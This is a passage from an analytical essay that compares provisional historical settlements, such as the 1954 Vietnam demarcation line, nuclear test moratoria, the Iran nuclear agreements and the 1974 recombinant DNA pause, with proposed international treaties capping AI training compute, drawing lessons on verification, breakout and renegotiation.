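The whaling ban fits neither group, because governments that oppose whaling would adopt it again today, while Norway and Japan reject it. It has protected whales, and EIA credits it with preventing the extinction of several species. But it has left the Commission unable to regulate or end the remaining commercial hunts.

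The arrangements that people came to welcome could change as circumstances did. GATT's members negotiated further tariff cuts and added new agreements. West Germany's legislators could amend most of the Basic Law with a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and did so dozens of times. The Korean weapons ban could change only by agreement between enemies, and one side abandoned it after four years. A training ceiling that the parties to a compute treaty could not adjust would be more like that ban, and as AI changed, they might keep the treaty in name but stop observing its limits.

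## Provisional settlements that collapsed or ended on schedule

The Korean armistice line has held for 73 years, but a similar line drawn across Vietnam in 1954 disappeared when North Vietnam conquered the south in 1975. The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also broke down. A pause in genetic research in the 1970s ended much as its organizers had planned.

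### Vietnam: a line that waited for an election

The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1954), which military commanders signed in Geneva on 20 July 1954, ended the war between France and the communist-led Viet Minh. It gave French Union forces 300 days to move south of a "provisional military demarcation line" and the Viet Minh's army the same time to move north of it. As in Korea, each side could replace worn-out weapons only piece for piece, through named entry points.

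The next day the Geneva Conference (1954) declared that the line was not a political or territorial boundary. It scheduled elections for July 1956 to unite the country, with consultations between the two zones to begin on 20 July 1955. The Korean commanders had only recommended a political conference, so on paper Vietnam's settlement was much more precise.

However, the southern government that would have to hold the elections had not agreed to them. A French officer signed for the southern side, although France had already granted the State of Vietnam independence. That state's prime minister, Ngo Dinh Diem, refused to endorse the accords (Thomas, 2024, *The Geneva Conference of 1954*). Diem said in January 1955 that the agreement did not bind his government, and he doubted that a vote in the communist north could be free. The United States supported the elections until May 1955, then backed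 Diem. Both dates passed without a meeting, and Hanoi proposed talks again in 1956, 1958, 1959 and 1960. This account comes from *Origins of the Insurgency in South Vietnam, 1954-1960*, in the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

A commission of Canadians, Indians and Poles supervised the agreement. Its decisions on the most serious violations had to be unanimous, and if a party ignored a recommendation, the commission could only inform the governments that had met in Geneva. Thomas notes that it could enforce the agreement only through publicity and moral pressure.

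The commission also lacked a starting count. According to the Pentagon Papers, nobody could establish how many weapons were in Vietnam in July 1954, so nobody could prove that a new shipment was an addition rather than a replacement. Both sides restricted the inspectors' access to ports and airfields. The commission did not directly address the charges of illegal arming until its reports of 1959 and 1961, when an insurgency was already under way in the south. A compute treaty would have the same problem if its parties disagreed about how many chips each owned on the first day.

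The failure to hold elections, by contrast, was public, and the governments that might have insisted on them had other priorities. The Pentagon Papers attribute Vietnam's different outcome from Korea and Germany mainly to troops. International forces guarded the boundaries in those countries, but the French army left Vietnam before the election date. The Viet Minh also had a covert network in the south, and North Korea had no equivalent. As an American military history, the study may give too much weight to troops, but it acknowledges that the evidence could not settle who had started the insurgency.

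Thomas offers a partial defense of the accords. They worked as a ceasefire between France and the Viet Minh, ending eight years of fighting and letting France withdraw, which was what the French government most wanted. They failed to produce a political settlement because an election would have given the whole country to one side. Whichever side expected to lose had a strong reason to prevent the vote, and no clause specified what would happen if it was not held.

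### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, while they and Britain negotiated a permanent ban. The halt had no treaty and no inspectors. After 14 months of talks, Eisenhower let the formal American commitment lapse in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). He declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce any resumption first. From January 1960, the moratorium rested on little more than each government's expectation that the other would also wait.

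Negotiators disagreed mostly about inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying. He had a reason to limit inspections even if nobody was cheating. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet officials feared that inspectors might discover how greatly their government had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. A register of AI chips could expose a government's weakness in the same way.

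Burr and Montford (2003) point out that pressure to resume testing grew on both sides. American military chiefs argued that waiting delayed new weapons. The Soviet Union moved first, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and it had exploded three devices by 5 September. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a Soviet negotiator later explained that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let it keep that advantage. This is a standard weakness of a freeze, which preserves the leader's advantage and so gives the follower the most to gain by ending it.

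American officials had worried about secret tests, but the Soviet government broke the moratorium openly. Its advantage came from preparing beforehand, which the moratorium did not forbid. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but it did not begin its own atmospheric series until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet announcement. Under a ban on AI training, a developer could likewise collect data, write software and do small trial runs, then start the forbidden run on the day its government left the agreement.

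A narrower treaty followed in August 1963. The superpowers had been close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and both leaders wrote at the end of that crisis that they wanted progress on arms control. The two sides still could not agree on inspections. At one point Soviet negotiators insisted on two to four a year and the Americans on eight to ten, and in the final talks Khrushchev refused any. They therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Negotiators over compute could similarly start with very large training runs and leave smaller ones until somebody can check them.

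### The moratorium that began in 1992

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month halt, which President Clinton extended until he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Although 188 countries have signed it and 179 have ratified it, it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified it, and nine of them have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

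The halt was meant to last nine months but has lasted 34 years without a treaty in force. One reason is that the United States would now gain least from testing, since it carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions and has the most data from them. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports specialists' view that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. In 1961, by contrast, the Soviet Union was behind and thought it would gain by testing, and nobody could impose a penalty large enough to stop it.

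Detection has also improved. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization, told Chernenko in the Russian-language interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the monitoring network is more than 90% complete. It will have 337 stations and laboratories to detect shock waves and airborne radioactive particles. Thirty-two are in Russia, which finished the last of them shortly after withdrawing its ratification and still sends the data. But inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

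That gap now threatens the moratorium. In 2026, the United States accused China of a very low-yield nuclear test in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). President Trump had already ordered tests "on an equal basis" in October 2025, citing other countries' programs. His energy secretary denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and the United States had carried out none by late September 2026. An explosion in Nevada on 30 September used only chemical explosives. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, conducted it to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

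*Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in mid-November a Russian envoy urged nuclear powers to keep strictly to their testing moratoria. He also said that it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests and that Russia would respond in proportion to any. The moratorium still holds, but an accusation that nobody can confirm or refute gives a government a reason to leave it. A compute agreement would face the same danger if a sensor detected suspicious activity and inspectors had no right to visit.

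### Iran: a well-inspected agreement that collapsed

Iran's case began with a provisional deal that worked. In November 2013, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on a six-month freeze starting in January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, gave up its stock enriched to nearly 20%, and stopped adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit its two enrichment plants every day. In return, Iran received some of its frozen oil money in installments.

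The parties extended the freeze twice in 2014 and then for a few days at a time in mid-2015, until they reached a full agreement on 14 July. The interim limits stayed in place until the new ones began in January 2016. Both sides had a reason to comply each month, since Iran was waiting for its next payment and the six powers could see that its program was not advancing. They were also negotiating a specific agreement to replace the freeze, whereas several of Cyprus's renewals came when no settlement was in sight.

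Under the 2015 agreement, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors monitored the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. An unusual snapback clause would restore the old UN sanctions 30 days after any participant notified the Security Council of a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

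The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States anyway and restored American sanctions. He objected that some limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. President Obama had made the agreement without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty, so his successor could leave it on his own.

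Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. From July 2019 it broke them in steps, usually announcing each one, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% typically used in weapons. Inspectors reported these breaches while they still had access. Iran restricted their access in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022, so verification deteriorated after the agreement had begun to fail.

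By Avenhaus's condition for deterrence, certain detection deters a violator who would lose anything by being caught. But even perfect inspection cannot deter a government that would rather face the response than keep complying. The American government took this view of the agreement in 2018. It had no need to hide its decision, and nobody could impose a penalty it cared about.

The snapback clause had mixed results. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but most Security Council members thought it had lost that right by leaving the deal. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August, and UN sanctions returned in late September, three weeks before the option expired. Russia and China refused to recognize their return. Snapback did not restore the limits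 on uranium, and inspectors could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%.

The dispute has continued as an armed conflict between the United States and Iran. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their joint declaration did not mention the conflict, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). All three countries had negotiated the 2015 agreement, but they promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, with no timetable.

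### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would put genes from animal viruses, including cancer-causing viruses, into DNA that bacteria copy. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease.

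Their letter also proposed a way to end the pause, calling for an international meeting early the next year and asking the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They replaced the general halt with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed only careful laboratory practice, riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained on hold. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no evidence of harm appeared.

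The pause had no inspectors, and a secret experiment in a university laboratory would have been almost impossible to detect. Even under the later guidelines, a team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but the episode became public only in 1977.

Several conditions made voluntary restraint easier. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on the same funders and journals, so a scientist who ignored the request risked losing access to both. The wait lasted about seven months, so scientists gave up little by complying. The work also offered almost no profit yet. Genentech, often called the first biotechnology company, was founded in 1976, after the meeting had ended the general halt.

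Critics objected that the scientists had written their own rules and had said little about weapons or the engineering of human beings. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments. After several months of study, a panel of residents recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the council made that advice local law in early 1977. This second pause also ended in conditions both sides could accept, set by people who did not work in the laboratories.

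### Four differences between lasting and failed settlements

The table compares these cases with the five that became permanent. Its entries are judgments, and it is easier to call a violation profitable once someone has committed it.

| Case | Did breaking it pay? | Did a breach show? | Was a successor ready? | Could change at home undo it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnam line, 1954 | Yes, for the side that could win the whole country | Missed elections did; new weapons often did not | No | Yes: the south's new government rejected the terms | War, and no line after 1975 |
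| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes, for the follower | Large tests did; small underground ones might not | No | Yes | Ended after almost three years |
| US test moratorium, 1992 | Little, for the leader | Yes, except very small tests | Signed, but not in force | Yes | 34 years so far |
| Iran interim deal, 2013 | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it was short | Replaced after two years |
| Iran agreement, 2015 | The US government thought so | Yes, until Iran cut access | No | Yes, and it did | US left in the third year |
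| DNA pause, 1974 | Little | Probably not | Yes | Little chance in seven months | Replaced by graded rules |
| Korean armistice | An attack did not; new weapons did | An attack would; new weapons often did not | No | Only at the risk of war | 73 years so far |
| UN force in Cyprus | Yes, for Turkey in 1974 | Yes | No | Yes: a coup led to the invasion | Force stayed; peace failed in 1974 |
| GATT | Little, since leavers lost low tariffs | Usually | Only in the 1990s | Yes, on 60 days' notice | 47 years, then replaced |
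| West Germany's Basic Law | Little | Yes | No | Only with large majorities | 77 years so far |
| Whaling moratorium | For a few countries | Not always | No | Yes, by objecting or leaving | 40 years so far, with exceptions |

The two groups do not differ in whether breaches were visible. Everyone could see that Vietnam had held no elections and that the United States had left the Iran agreement. Detecting a breach matters when someone is willing and able to respond to it.

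The two short arrangements with a planned successor, the Iran interim deal and the DNA pause, were replaced in an orderly way. The arrangements in Korea, Cyprus and West Germany had none and lasted anyway. A planned successor therefore seems to help mainly with ending a partition well, since a partition can survive without one if its collapse would be worse than keeping it.

A change of government endangers an agreement when the new government expects to gain by leaving. Acting alone, an American president could leave the Iran nuclear agreement, and one did. A president could probably have resumed nuclear testing at any time since the 1990s, but none has, because successive administrations saw little to gain from it. GATT was also easy to leave, but this did little harm because its members saw little to gain by leaving.

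That makes the first column the most informative, though 11 hand-picked cases cannot prove it. Negotiators might therefore do more to preserve a compute partition by making it more valuable to stay in than by adding a second layer of inspections. The Iran interim deal did this with payments in installments, and a compute partition could do it with access to chips.

### How far the cases apply to compute

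The political lessons of these cases carry over most easily to compute treaties. A compute treaty could also leave out a government it depends on, as the Geneva accords did, or rest on one president's signature. The physical lessons carry over less well, for three reasons.

Chips lose their value over time, while the land on either side of the Korean line is still worth fighting over after 73 years. Suppose that Arden, the invented country from earlier examples, seals 400,000 H100s, about 2% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, those chips would be 0.13% of it after three years. Arden would then gain little by breaking the seals, and Brenn would gain little from its right to inspect them. A partition of existing chips therefore matters less each year unless it also covers new ones. The weapons rules in the Korea and Vietnam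 settlements did cover replacements, and inspectors found those rules the hardest to apply.

Growth also weakens fixed limits on compute. Negotiators could calculate Iran's breakout time because the amount of uranium a bomb needs doesn't change. But at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a hidden cluster that needed 12 months to train a dangerous model when a treaty began would need four months a year later and about 40 days the year after. A compute ceiling would therefore have to fall repeatedly, with a renegotiation each time, whereas Iran's limits could stay fixed for a decade.

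The third difference is how quickly a party can cross the line. The armies in Vietnam had 300 days to regroup, in front of inspectors. Iran needed weeks or months to install or reconfigure centrifuges before it could enrich more uranium. A data center could run models for customers in the morning and train one in the afternoon if the two uses were separated only by software, and outsiders would see no change except perhaps in its power use or network traffic. A software boundary is therefore more like the DNA pause than a demilitarized zone, because AI developers, like the scientists, could cross the line unobserved. However, the scientists of 1974 had careers to protect and no product to sell, while today's AI developers compete for very large revenues.

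Fast changes can also help a partition. Anthropic shut off two models within hours of the government's order in June 2026 and restored them when the controls ended, whereas the bombing of Iran's plants and the flight of Vietnam's refugees could not be reversed so easily. Two governments could easily test a software limit for a month, then adjust it. They could also make chips stop by default, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. None of the older cases involved a boundary of that kind. A physical measure, such as removing the cables between racks, would restore some of the delay that the older lines had and make those cases a closer comparison.
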